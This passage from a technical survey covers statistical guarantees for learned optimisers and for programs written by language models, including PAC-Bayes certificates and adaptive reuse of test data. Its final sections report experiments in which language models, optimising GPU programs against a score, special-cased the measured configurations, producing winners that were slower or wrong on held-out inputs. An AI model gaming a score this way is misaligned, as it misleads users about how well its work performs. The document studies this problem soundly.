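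One example is sequence alignment, which lines up two strands of DNA to find the parts that match. The algorithm rewards matching letters and subtracts penalties for mismatches, for inserted or deleted letters, and for gaps. Biologists disagree about how large the penalties should be, and small changes can matter. In one constructed case, as the penalty for insertions and deletions rises, the share of letter pairs aligned correctly goes from 4/6 to 5/6, back to 4/6 and up to 5/6 again, so performance is erratic but still constant within each of only four ranges of the penalty.

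For any two sequences of length L, the three-penalty method can produce only on the order of L^1.5 different alignments, whatever the penalties. Balcan and colleagues show that its pseudo-dimension is of order ln L and that no lower-order bound is possible. In a more general version that rewards or penalises arbitrary features, the number of boundaries may grow faster than exponentially with L. Even then, their bound on the pseudo-dimension is only of order L ln L for a fixed number of features.

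### Programs written by a language model

The programs a language model can write can be counted by length, even though they have no short list of settings to tune, because every program is a string of bits. The number N of programs of up to ℓ bits is at most 2^(ℓ+1) − 1, so ln N is less than (ℓ + 1) × 0.693. Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Programming*, apply this count to programs that solve recurring optimisation problems. The table gives the number of workloads needed for a margin of a tenth of the range at 95% confidence. It includes the two-threshold packing rule of Herrmann and Pallez, with whole-number thresholds and bins of 150 units.

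| The developer chooses from | Number of candidates | Workloads needed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed algorithm | 1 | 150 |
| Settings of the two-threshold packing rule | 11,476 | about 620 |
| Programs of up to 200 bits | about 2²⁰¹ | about 7,100 |
| Programs of up to 8,000 bits | about 2⁸⁰⁰¹ | about 277,000 |

At eight bits per character, 200 bits is 25 characters, enough for one short formula. A program of 8,000 bits has 1,000 characters, perhaps 30 lines, and much generated code is longer. A more compact notation would reduce the number of bits, but the developer has to choose it before seeing the sample.

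Koganti and colleagues' proposition is slightly weaker than the bound used for the table. It limits the chosen program's expected running time, averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so it has no confidence level. Requiring 95% confidence adds only 150 workloads, because the program's length accounts for nearly all of the workloads required.

Their experiments used far fewer workloads than either version requires. For each of 21 kinds of problem, a language model examined 64 training workloads, proposed features they might share, and wrote a solver to exploit them. The solvers reached 97% of the best possible quality on average and ran 345 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. With 64 workloads, the proposition's margin is 1.04 times the full range for a 200-bit program and 6.6 times for an 8,000-bit program. Both bounds are vacuous, meaning that they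 are true but exclude no possible outcome.

The evidence that these solvers work comes from a separate test on 500 new workloads for each kind of problem. The program was fixed before this test, so the inequality for a single algorithm applies. It gives a margin of about 5.5% of the range, regardless of the program's length.

The count must also include any data stored with the program. Otherwise, a developer could save the answers to every training workload in a data file and claim the program was short. Koganti and colleagues' solvers come with a summary computed from the training workloads, such as a template for colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Storing one of four colours for each of 169 points would take 338 bits, more than the whole 200-bit heuristic.

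Such small samples work well in practice partly because the bound counts every string of the given length, and most of these are gibberish that no language model would write. PAC-Bayes bounds can account for this by giving likelier candidates more weight in advance. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose programs for tasks such as recognising prime numbers, and picked the one that did best on a separate validation set. This often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. Trying every program would have been infeasible, since there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten characters.

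A further advantage of their method is that the model was never given the validation results. The validation set therefore could not influence which programs the model proposed, so the union bound needs to cover only the programs actually tried. Nine candidates would require about 260 validation workloads, however long the programs are. According to Galanti (2026), in an essay also called *Distribution-Aware Programming*, the system he built with Koganti and colleagues had nine candidate slots for each kind of problem. But the system used validation results to revise its candidates between rounds, and a union bound over nine programs does not cover a search that reuses its evaluation workloads in this way.

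Checking a program for correctness takes fewer tests than bounding a numerical measure such as running time, as above, provided that the program makes no mistakes on the sample. A program that is wrong on more than 1% of workloads has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, because 0.99 to the power 300 is 0.049. Singhal and colleagues combine this calculation with a count of programs by length. Under their bound, about 1,530 error-free tests are enough to conclude that a 200-bit program is wrong on at most 10% of workloads, and an 8,000-bit program needs about 56,000. These bounds hold only if the tests are drawn from P. Sarkar's faulty softmax program passed every test at a fixed input size, and repeating those tests with new numbers would have supported a conclusion only about that size.

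### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a developer uses 7,100 workloads to pick a 200-bit heuristic. The bound guarantees that, with 95% probability, the heuristic's average cost over P exceeds its measured score by less than a tenth of the range. The 95% is the probability of drawing a sample for which this holds, not the share of workloads on which the heuristic will do well.

A bound on average running time also doesn't limit how long any single workload will take to the same degree. If the average is at most a fifth of the time-out, at most a fifth of workloads can reach the time-out, but we can't tell from the bound which ones. This matters for cases like the television auction, which was essentially a single workload.

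The bound can also hold when the design fails on every workload of a rare type. In the earlier two-workload example, the learned design averages 0.52 when 5% of workloads are of type B, the slow type. If the measured score is about the same and the time-out is 4, adding the margin of 0.4 gives 0.92, still below the baseline's 1. The developer can correctly conclude that the design is faster on average, even though every type B workload reaches the time-out. In general, when the margin is a tenth of the range, any type that makes up less than 10% of workloads can hit the time-out every time and add less than the margin to the average. A sample of 7,100 would contain about 355 type B workloads, so breaking the scores down by type would make the problem obvious.

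The guarantee also applies only to the distribution P. Testing the bin-packing rule FSW on a million more sequences like those it was evolved on would not have shown that it would come last on the benchmark suite. Koganti and colleagues acknowledge that their solvers may likewise get worse when the distribution shifts, and recommend stating the assumed distribution.

The chosen design may be far from the best one possible. Galanti calls the guarantee "class-relative", because samples can help find a good program only if the family contains one. Even within the family, a language model tries only a tiny fraction of the 2⁸⁰⁰¹ possible programs, so the guarantee of coming within 2ε of the family's best doesn't apply. The developer learns roughly how good the chosen program is, but not how much better another might have been.

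## PAC-Bayes bounds for learned optimisers

A learned optimiser is a program too, so its developer could count every version it might take and apply the union bound. With neural networks, the count is far too large for the bound to be useful. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, studied several learned optimisers, including TiLISTA, which has 131,092 adjustable weights. At 32 bits per weight, TiLISTA has about 2^4,200,000 possible versions, and the union bound would need about 145 million sample problems to give a margin of a tenth of the range. Sambharya and Stellato obtained a useful guarantee with 50,000.

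Counting every version as a separate candidate is wasteful, because changing the last digit of one weight rarely changes how the optimiser behaves. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the count with a measure of how far training has moved the weights from an initial guess.

### From a count to a distance

The initial guess is a probability distribution over weights, the prior Q₀, which the developer chooses before looking at the sample problems. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior Q, which favours weights that did well on the sample. To run the optimiser, the developer draws a set of weights at random from Q. Despite its name, the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. A PAC-Bayes bound, as defined in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), holds for all posteriors at once, so the developer can choose Q after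 seeing the data.

The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q ‖ Q₀) = the average of ln(q(θ)/q₀(θ)) over weights θ drawn from Q

Here q and q₀ are the probability densities of Q and Q₀. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q moves away from Q₀ or narrows. If the prior is uniform over N programs and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln N, the same term as in the union bound.

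The PAC-Bayes complexity term is smaller because it allows weights to be imprecise. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the mean to 1 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. The divergence for that weight is 2.3, whereas counting the possible values of a 32-bit number adds 22.2 for every weight. A weight whose distribution doesn't change adds nothing to the divergence.

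Sambharya and Stellato use a bound that David McAllester published in 1998. It concerns a yes-or-no outcome: a run fails if its error is still above a chosen tolerance after a fixed number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent sample problems, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r̂(Q) ‖ r(Q)) ≤ B, where B = (1/n) × [KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(n/δ)]

In this formula, r̂(Q) is the failure rate on the sample problems, averaged over weights drawn from Q, and r(Q) is the same average over the whole distribution of problems. The lowercase kl measures the gap between two failure rates: kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The largest r(Q) that satisfies the inequality is the certified failure rate.

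A simpler version, r(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √(B/2), is easier to work with but looser. If B is 0.01 and no run fails, it bounds the failure rate at 7%, compared with 1% for the exact version.

Learned optimisers sometimes diverge, so their error has no upper limit. Counting failures avoids this difficulty because a failure rate can never exceed 1. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) instead bounds the average loss, even when the loss has no upper limit, by making assumptions about the optimiser. Sambharya and Stellato object that such assumptions can be restrictive and hard to verify in practice.

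### Training on the bound

If a developer trained the optimiser in the usual way and computed the bound afterwards, the divergence would probably be very large. Sambharya and Stellato therefore train the optimiser to minimise the certified failure rate. Their posterior gives each weight its own normal distribution. At each training step, they draw a set of weights, run the optimiser on the sample problems, and use the gradient of the certified rate to adjust the distributions' means and spreads. Since a yes-or-no outcome has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smooth curve during training.

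In many cases this procedure pushed B almost to zero by keeping the weights close to the prior, so the guarantee was tight but the optimiser had learned very little. Sambharya and Stellato fixed this with a penalty that holds B near a target. They tried six targets, from 0.01 to 0.3, and used a union bound to account for choosing among them. With 50,000 problems, even the loosest target limits the total divergence to about 15,000, or 0.11 per weight for TiLISTA.

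Because the bound leaves little room for the learned weights to diverge from the prior, the choice of prior matters a great deal. TiLISTA's weights are mostly the entries of one large matrix, and Sambharya and Stellato centre its prior on values they can calculate without any training data. The bound then penalises only departures from an already sensible matrix. They also let training tune the spread of the prior. A prior normally cannot depend on the training sample, so they round the spread to a grid fixed in advance and apply a union bound over the grid. Sucker and colleagues also let data shape the prior, and use it to control how much certainty of convergence they give up for speed.

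After training, Sambharya and Stellato calculate the final guarantee. They draw many sets of weights from the posterior and run each for a fixed number of steps on every training problem. For TiLISTA, they draw 20,000 sets, which makes a billion runs. The share of failures is only an estimate of r̂(Q), because the draws don't cover the whole posterior. They use a bound for a single average, like the one for a single algorithm in the previous section, to get an upper limit on r̂(Q) from this estimate. McAllester's bound then converts that limit into an upper limit on r(Q). Each bound has a small probability of failing, as does the choice among six targets. Subtracting these probabilities from one leaves a confidence of 99.988%.

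### Certified and observed performance

TiLISTA recovers a signal with 512 entries, about 90% of them zero, from 256 noisy measurements. It belongs to a family of learned optimisers based on ISTA, a hand-designed method that takes gradient steps and sets small entries to zero. Sambharya and Stellato ran each optimiser for ten steps and measured the squared error relative to the signal, in decibels. An all-zero answer scores 0, and every 10 decibels below that is a tenfold reduction in error. The table gives the error that each optimiser stays below in 90% of cases. The observed figures come from 1,000 new problems.

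| Optimiser | Learned weights | Observed error (dB) | Certified error (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | none | −0.1 | – |
| FISTA (a faster hand-designed version) | none | −1.6 | – |
| LISTA | 3,932,170 | −1.3 | 0 |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −30.3 | −28 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −29.5 | −25 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −41.0 | −39 |

For GLISTA, the certificate limits the error to about 0.013% of the signal in 90% of cases, far below the error of the hand-designed methods in the test. For LISTA, the certified error is no better than that of an all-zero answer. LISTA also did worse than FISTA in the test, so training on the bound produced a poor optimiser as well as a poor certificate. Sambharya and Stellato attribute this to the number of weights, which makes B large and hard to reduce. PAC-Bayes therefore works with far more weights than counting does, but too many weights can still make the bound loose.

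They give worst-case figures for hand-designed optimisers but not for learned ones. A hand-designed optimiser is a single fixed algorithm, so the divergence term is zero and B shrinks to ln(2/δ)/n. The tasks included tracking a vehicle from noisy measurements and steering a quadcopter along a path. The next table shows how many steps the solver needed to reach a given tolerance on 90% of problems, with certificates based on 1,000 sample problems. The tolerance applies to the residual, which measures how much one more step would change the answer.

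| Task | Tolerance | Observed steps | Certified steps | Worst-case steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracking | 0.01 | 144 | 154 | 64 million |
| Vehicle tracking | 0.0001 | 317 | 328 | 640 billion |
| Quadcopter | 0.01 | 1,367 | 1,509 | 83 million |
| Quadcopter | 0.001 | 2,779 | 4,151 | 8.3 billion |

The worst-case figures are Sambharya and Stellato's own estimates, and they say better ones may be possible. The figures come from a theorem that covers every problem in a very broad class, however unusual, and in that class ten times the accuracy can take 100 times as many steps. The certificate's figure is much smaller partly because it excludes up to 10% of the problems and everything outside the sampled distribution.

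Certifying a low failure rate requires more data. With ten sample problems and no failures, the true failure rate could still be 63% at the confidence Sambharya and Stellato require, so they cannot certify any result for 90% of problems. Even with 1,000 sample problems, the certified number of steps for 99% of quadcopter problems at a tolerance of 0.001 was 19,364, about three times the observed 6,370. In another experiment, they trained a small network's starting weights so that it could learn a new sine curve from five points. The certified failure rate never fell below 5%, even with 50,000 training tasks.

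### Convergence from finite runs

A certificate for the first ten steps of a run doesn't cover any later steps. Optimisation theorists usually want a proof of convergence, meaning that the successive answers settle on a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Nobody can observe convergence directly, because a run that looks settled after 500 steps could still move away from that point at step 501.

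Developers often ensure that a learned optimiser converges by restricting its updates so that a classical proof applies. *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (Sucker and Ochs, 2024) objects that these restrictions also make the optimiser perform more like a hand-designed one. It leaves the updates unrestricted and looks for properties of the optimiser's run that imply convergence.

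They take these properties from a theorem that Hedy Attouch and colleagues published in 2013. Write zₜ for the answer after t steps and f for the loss. The theorem requires positive constants a and b such that, at every step,

f(zₜ₊₁) + a × ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² ≤ f(zₜ)

‖gradient of f at zₜ₊₁‖ ≤ b × ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖

The first inequality requires each step to reduce the loss by an amount that depends on the step's length. The second prevents the steps from shrinking to zero while the gradient is still large. The iterates must also stay within a bounded region, and the loss must belong to a broad class that includes most functions that arise in practice. A run that meets these conditions converges to a critical point.

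A loss that falls at every step doesn't guarantee that an optimiser converges to a minimum, and Sucker and Ochs give two examples. Steps to the right of length 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on always reduce the function e^(−z), but the iterates go to infinity. On ½x² + ½y², an optimiser that shrinks x by 10% at each step and never changes y also reduces the loss every time, but it converges to a point where x is zero and y is unchanged, which is not the minimum.

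Because the conditions together imply convergence, a run is at least as likely to converge as it is to meet them. Sucker and Ochs can therefore measure how often runs on the sample problems meet the conditions and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to that share. For large samples, the result is approximately

probability of convergence ≥ measured share − [KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

where λ is a positive constant that can be larger for larger samples.

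The conditions don't restrict the updates, but the bound is useless unless the optimiser meets them often. Ordinary training produced a fast optimiser that rarely met them. Sucker and Ochs then trained it in rounds of 1,000 iterations, keeping the result of each round only if the share of successful runs had risen, until that share reached about 90%. They describe this process as difficult, slow and not guaranteed to work. They used 500 problems to build the prior, another 500 to check the rounds, and 250 to compute the bound.

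In the first experiment, the learned optimiser minimised quadratic functions of 200 variables. It converged much faster than the heavy-ball method, a hand-designed optimiser, run with the settings that give the best worst-case performance on these functions. The bound guaranteed convergence on about 75% of problems. The observed share was substantially higher, because many runs converged without meeting the conditions.

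In the second experiment, the optimiser trained a 351-parameter network to fit 50 noisy points from a polynomial. The optimiser reduced the loss faster than Adam, whose step size Sucker and Ochs had tuned over 100 values. The bound guaranteed convergence on about 92% of problems. Sucker and Ochs could not check convergence directly here, so they estimated the critical points by continuing each run with 50,000 tiny gradient steps.

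These percentages depend on treating a finite run as infinite. Over 500 steps, dividing the largest gradient by the shortest step always gives a value of b that satisfies the second inequality. Sucker and Ochs point this out for the quadratic problems and check only the first inequality. That one is nearly as easy to satisfy, since any finite run in which every step reduces the loss satisfies it for some a. The optimiser that never changes y would pass the same check. On the quadratic problems, Sucker and Ochs could confirm convergence separately because the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁶, but they had no such confirmation for the 92%. They acknowledge that finite runs give only an approximation to their theorem, and argue that enough steps will bring the optimiser sufficiently close to a critical point.

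### What the guarantees depend on

Like the bounds in the previous section, these certificates apply only to the distribution that supplied the sample problems, which may be narrower than it appears. Successive problems from one quadcopter flight resemble each other, so they are not independent. Sambharya and Stellato pooled problems from many simulated flights and drew from the pool at random with replacement, which makes the draws independent. The certificate then covers further draws from that pool, and it covers a new flight only to the extent that the pool represents it.

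The general-purpose learned optimisers described earlier have a more basic problem with their training tasks. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 on four image tasks. With n = 4 and 95% confidence, McAllester's bound on the failure rate is 67%, even if the optimiser succeeded on all four tasks and training never moved it from its prior. The four tasks were also not a random sample of the tasks that users would later bring.

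Proving convergence separately is one way to rely less on the distribution. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) starts from a hand-designed algorithm that converges at a known rate and adds a learned correction. It limits the correction so that the error still shrinks exponentially on every function in a stated class, and uses PAC-Bayes only for average performance. If the distribution changes within the class, the optimiser may become slower but will still converge. This requires the kind of restriction on updates that Sucker and Ochs wanted to avoid.

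The choice of metric also limits what a certificate guarantees. In the vehicle-tracking task, Sambharya and Stellato certify that on 86% of problems, every estimated state is within 0.1 of the optimal one after 30 steps. The optimal state is the exact solution of the optimisation problem, which may differ from the vehicle's true position and speed. If the noise model is wrong, the certificate can hold even when the estimate is far from those true values.

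A metric can also be too coarse to distinguish good answers from very good ones. *Deep FlexQP* (Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic loss that stays informative when errors are tiny, and reports much tighter certificates as a result. The learned solver handles quadratic problems, often as steps within a larger nonlinear solver. The certificate covers only the quadratic steps, not the final nonlinear answer. Each quadratic problem also depends on the answer to the previous one, so the solver influences which problems it is given next.

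Every certificate applies to a set number of steps. A guarantee of eventual convergence cannot replace it because, as *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) notes, such a guarantee doesn't directly imply one for any finite number of steps. The number of steps also doesn't determine the running time, since each step can be slow, as with Choi and colleagues' optimiser.

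A run that converges on time may still end at a critical point that is a poor local minimum, or a saddle point from which the loss can still decrease. In the network-training experiment, even the lowest possible loss would only mean a close fit to 50 noisy points. If the loss is a surrogate's prediction, convergence gives the engineer no information about the real hardware.

For convex problems, where every critical point is a global minimum, a bound can limit the distance from the best possible loss. Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, study problems with two blocks of variables, which a solver improves in turn. They train separate networks for each round, and show that after K rounds

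loss − best possible loss ≤ ρ^K × Φ₀ + C × [ρ^(K−1) × Δ₁ + ρ^(K−2) × Δ₂ + … + Δ_K]

Here Φ₀ depends on how bad the starting point is, Δₖ is the error the networks make in round k, C is a constant, and ρ is a number below 1. Earlier errors count for less, so with ρ = 0.8 and 20 rounds, an error in the first round counts for 1.4% as much as the same error in the last. But the networks' errors may never vanish, so the loss can level off above the minimum.

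Häusner and colleagues combine this inequality with PAC-Bayes to bound the expected gap on new problems from the same distribution. They centre the prior for each round's weights on the previous round's weights, so the penalty in the bound depends only on how much the weights change between rounds. In their experiments, the learned scheme was 5 to 13 times faster than a comparable hand-designed method at the same accuracy.

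Their bound, like McAllester's, applies to an average over random weights, but most engineers want to deploy one fixed set. Sucker and Ochs spread their posterior over a finite list of candidates and use the most probable one, although the bound covers only the average. If the average failure rate is 8% and that candidate has a posterior probability of one half, its own failure rate could be as high as 16%. With normal distributions, as in Sambharya and Stellato's method, any single set of weights has probability zero, so a bound on the average doesn't limit that set's failure rate.

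A developer who wants a guarantee on one set of weights can test them on new problems, as Koganti and colleagues did with their solvers. With 1,000 new problems and 99.99% confidence, B in the single-algorithm bound is 0.0099, about the same as the tightest target Sambharya and Stellato tried with 50,000 training problems. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are too few sample problems to set any aside, or when the developer wants training to favour weights that generalise.

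## How searching against a score makes the score unreliable

A test on new problems gives a fair measurement of a finished design. If the developer then changes the design in response to the result and tests it again on the same problems, the new design depends on those problems, and Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a design chosen without them, no longer applies. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and a design loop does it with its workloads in every round. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, warned that adaptive reuse can easily make even data set aside for testing unreliable.

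In a made-up example, a search tries 100 small changes to a program, none of which has any real effect. Each change raises or lowers the score on the sample by chance, typically by 0.1 points. A developer who tests the changes separately and keeps only the best will overestimate its effect by about 0.25 points. A search that keeps every change that seems to help will keep about 50, with an average apparent gain of 0.08 points. If these gains add together, the measured score rises by 4 points while the population performance stays the same.

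The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives general rates for the gap between measured and true performance. For k models fixed in advance and n test examples, the gap is at most of order √(ln k / n). If the analyst chooses each model in light of earlier results, the gap can reach order √(k/n). For 1,000 models, √(ln k) is about 2.6 and √k is about 32.

### A bound based on feedback

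The union bound needs a family of designs fixed in advance, and the family of all programs a language model could write is too large to be practical. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) counts only the programs that a search could have reached with the feedback it received.

Let k be the total feedback in bits, N the number of workloads, B the range of possible scores and β the permitted probability of error. If the workloads are independent draws from P, then with probability at least 1 − β, no design the search tried has a population performance worse than its measured score by more than

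B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The proof uses a list of every program the search might propose. The language model's random choices are independent of the workloads, so we can treat them as made beforehand. The first proposal is then fixed, because it comes before any feedback. If the only feedback is whether each program beat the best so far, there are two possible second proposals, four possible third proposals, and so on. Ten rounds allow 1,023 possible proposals, or 1,024 programs including the starting one. In general, the list contains at most 2^(k+1) programs.

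Nobody could write this list down, but it doesn't depend on which workloads the developer draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each program on it. The union bound then covers them all, including those on the one path the search actually follows. This argument is standard, and Dwork and colleagues used a similar method based on description length. Gallego also proves that the rate cannot be improved by more than a constant factor when programs can recognise the workload they are running on.

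His worked example is a search of ten rounds on three configurations, each defined by a workload's size and settings. At 95% confidence, one bit of feedback per round gives a margin of 1.33 times the whole range of scores. The system he studied returned three speeds per round. At 64 bits per speed, that is 1,920 bits over the ten rounds, which gives a margin of 14.9 times the range. Both bounds are vacuous because their margins are wider than the range itself. The table shows how many workloads the formula requires for a margin of a tenth of the range.

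| Feedback in each of ten rounds | Total bits | Workloads needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed design, tested once) | 0 | about 150 |
| Better than the best so far, or not | 10 | about 530 |
| One average score, rounded to 16 levels | 40 | about 1,600 |
| One average score as a 64-bit number | 640 | about 22,000 |
| Three 64-bit numbers | 1,920 | about 67,000 |

The last row assumes that the system returns only three numbers per round when it has 67,000 workloads. If it returned a separate speed for every workload, the feedback would grow as fast as the sample, and the margin would stay near 15 times the range however many workloads the developer added. Certifying a search of 1,000 rounds with one bit of feedback per round requires about 35,000 workloads, compared with about 500 for a choice among 1,000 programs fixed in advance.

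These figures are pessimistic because the bound has to allow for a proposer that exploits every digit of a measured speed. Most of those digits are timing noise, and no realistic proposer would exploit them all.

### Why reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused machine-learning benchmarks for years with less damage than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of severe overfitting. When other researchers collected fresh test data for well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their relative progress stayed largely the same.

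A well-known explanation, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best result so far. Most submissions don't improve on it, so they reveal little about the test data. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria and users may weight them as they like, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of criteria also grows like log k, the necessary test set is of order √k in the worst case. Hardware designers often have several criteria, such as speed and chip area, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

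In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had language-model agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. Some agents saw exact validation scores, while others learned only whether each model had beaten their best so far. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as the others or better.

With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin was 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. Gallego's formula would give 6.2 points for 50 bits. Bertran and colleagues get a tighter bound by counting only the possible positions of the few improvements, since most answers are "no".

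The same agents overfitted badly when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Their ordinary searches had two advantages over many design loops, in that they used thousands of randomly drawn examples and the agents could not look at them.

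### Searches for faster GPU programs

Gallego's experiments had neither advantage. They used two sets of tasks for Apple's GPUs. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten scientific tasks, such as simulating waves or magnets, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* added Metal-ZK, a set of 12 cryptographic tasks. For every task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up a working program.

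Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model wrote one new version of the program, and the system ran it on three configurations and reported its speed and correctness on each. The score was the geometric mean of the three speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, or zero if any output was wrong. The system kept the new version only if it beat the best score so far. After the search, the system ran the winner on a fourth configuration not used in scoring. Nobody asked the models to exploit the test, and the task descriptions specified programs that worked with general settings.

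Of the 65 completed searches, 53 produced a win, meaning a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. Of these wins, 37 were also correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration. Of the other 16 (30% of the wins), two gave wrong results on that configuration, ten were slower than the original, and four ran at about the same speed. The table shows seven of these 16.

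| Task | Model | Measured speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Binary-field multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Sumcheck (a step in cryptographic proofs) | Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Random sampling | Opus 4.7 | 10.6× | wrong results |
| Table lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong results |
| Sorting curve points into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
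| Wave simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26× | 1.00× |

### How the winning programs failed

In nine of the 16 failures, the search had tuned the program only for the measured configurations. The Fourier transform is the clearest example. The original program used the standard fast method, which takes eight steps per output at length 256. GPT-5.5 wrote very fast routines for the three measured lengths, 32, 64 and 128, and used a direct calculation for every other length. At the held-out length of 256, that calculation takes 256 multiplications per output, which Gallego puts at about 32 times as much arithmetic as the fast method. The program gave the right answer but took more than four times as long as the original.

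In the sumcheck task, every measured configuration had the parameter d set to 2. Opus wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slower general path for all others. The held-out configuration had d = 3, so it used the slower path.

The slowdown in binary-field multiplication would be much harder to find by reading the code, because the program contains no special case. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use a small table, which each thread keeps in its registers, the fastest storage on the GPU. The program uses the subroutine three times per thread in the measured configurations but 15 times in the held-out one. There, the registers overflow into slower memory, and the program runs about three times slower than the original. Gallego found no mention of the held-out configuration in Opus's ten rounds of reasoning. Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote versions of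 the program that ran more than four times as fast as the original on that configuration.

Both programs with wrong results had faults in code the search had never tested properly. The sampling program draws random points in d dimensions, and the search measured it at d = 8, 16 and 32. Opus wrote a separate version for each of these values and used the d = 32 version for every other value. At d = 24, the program therefore processed 32 entries where the data had 24, and the spread of its samples was far from the target. Gemini's program kept a general method for other dimensions, while GPT-5.5's had a version for d = 24 as well as a general fallback. These two programs were correct at d = 24 and ran more than 17 times as fast as the original.

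In the lookup task, Gemini wrote code for a second number system that none of the measured configurations used. One constant in it was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion, but the error couldn't lower the score because that code never ran during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the same constant correctly, and its program was 27 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration.

Three programs relied on a strategy that suited the measured data. The bucket task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up the points in each one. In the measured data, the points were spread evenly across the buckets, and Gemini's program assigned each bucket to one of the GPU's parallel workers. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the points, so one worker had to process them one after another while others were mostly idle.

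The other two failures of this kind involved grid size. On a simulation of magnetism, Opus's winning program had a mean speed-up of 1.13 across the measured grids, although it was about 4% slower than the original on both of the larger ones. It must therefore have been nearly 1.6 times as fast on the smallest. On the held-out grid, which was between the two larger ones in size, it was 6% slower. The slowdown on larger grids was already visible in the separate measurements, but not in the mean.

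The last two failures were harmless. The original wave simulation already ran at about 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out grid, so no program could have been much faster. Opus's version did run faster on the smallest measured grid, where there was room for improvement.

Specialised code is not a fault in itself. *KernelBench-Verified* argues that fitting a program to known input sizes is the main reason hand-written GPU programs beat general libraries. GPT-5.5's sampling program was highly specialised, but it had a sound fallback. Specialisation becomes a problem when a search rewards only the measured case, because even a working general path can then become slower without affecting the score.

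### The programs that held up

Some of the 37 successes were large, genuine improvements. On one cryptographic task, Opus's program was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 2.71 times as fast on the held-out one, which used a different elliptic curve. The program read the curve's details at run time and had no special cases for particular curves.

However, a program needed only a 5% speed-up on the held-out configuration to count as a success, so it could lose most of its advantage and still pass. The speed-up from Opus's program for the bucket task fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, and the speed-up from its lookup program fell from 44× to 4.8×.

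Four other successes are doubtful. The descriptions of three Metal-ZK tasks had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning programs contained code written specially for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. In the four cases where the winner had special code with the disclosure, the winner without the disclosure had none, and in one case the held-out speed-up dropped from 2.31× to 0.68×. The number of successes was similar, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without it.

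That leaves 19 successes in Metal-ZK and 14 in Metal-Sci. In nine of the Metal-ZK successes, the held-out speed-up was at least as large as the measured one, so searching against a score doesn't always make it misleading.

### How far the results can be trusted

All the experiments ran on one chip, the Apple M1 Pro, with one search for each task and model. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, and wins on the same task are probably related. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches, one success recurred almost exactly. The sumcheck search again produced a program 11% slower than the original on the held-out configuration, but for a different reason. In the binary-field search, no new program beat the original, so the threefold slowdown did not recur.

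Some of the small slowdowns in *Metal-Sci* may be timing noise. On the heat-flow task, the searches with Opus and GPT-5.5 never replaced the original program, so their final programs were the same code as the original. *Metal-Sci* still reports them as 14% and 18% slower than the original on the held-out grid. The slowdowns on the magnetism task were no larger. The fourfold slowdown of the Fourier transform is well beyond this noise and has a clear cause in the code.

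The explanations for the failures are less certain than the measurements. A language model assigned each failure to a category, and Gallego checked the evidence. A second language model, which did not see the first one's answers, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases.

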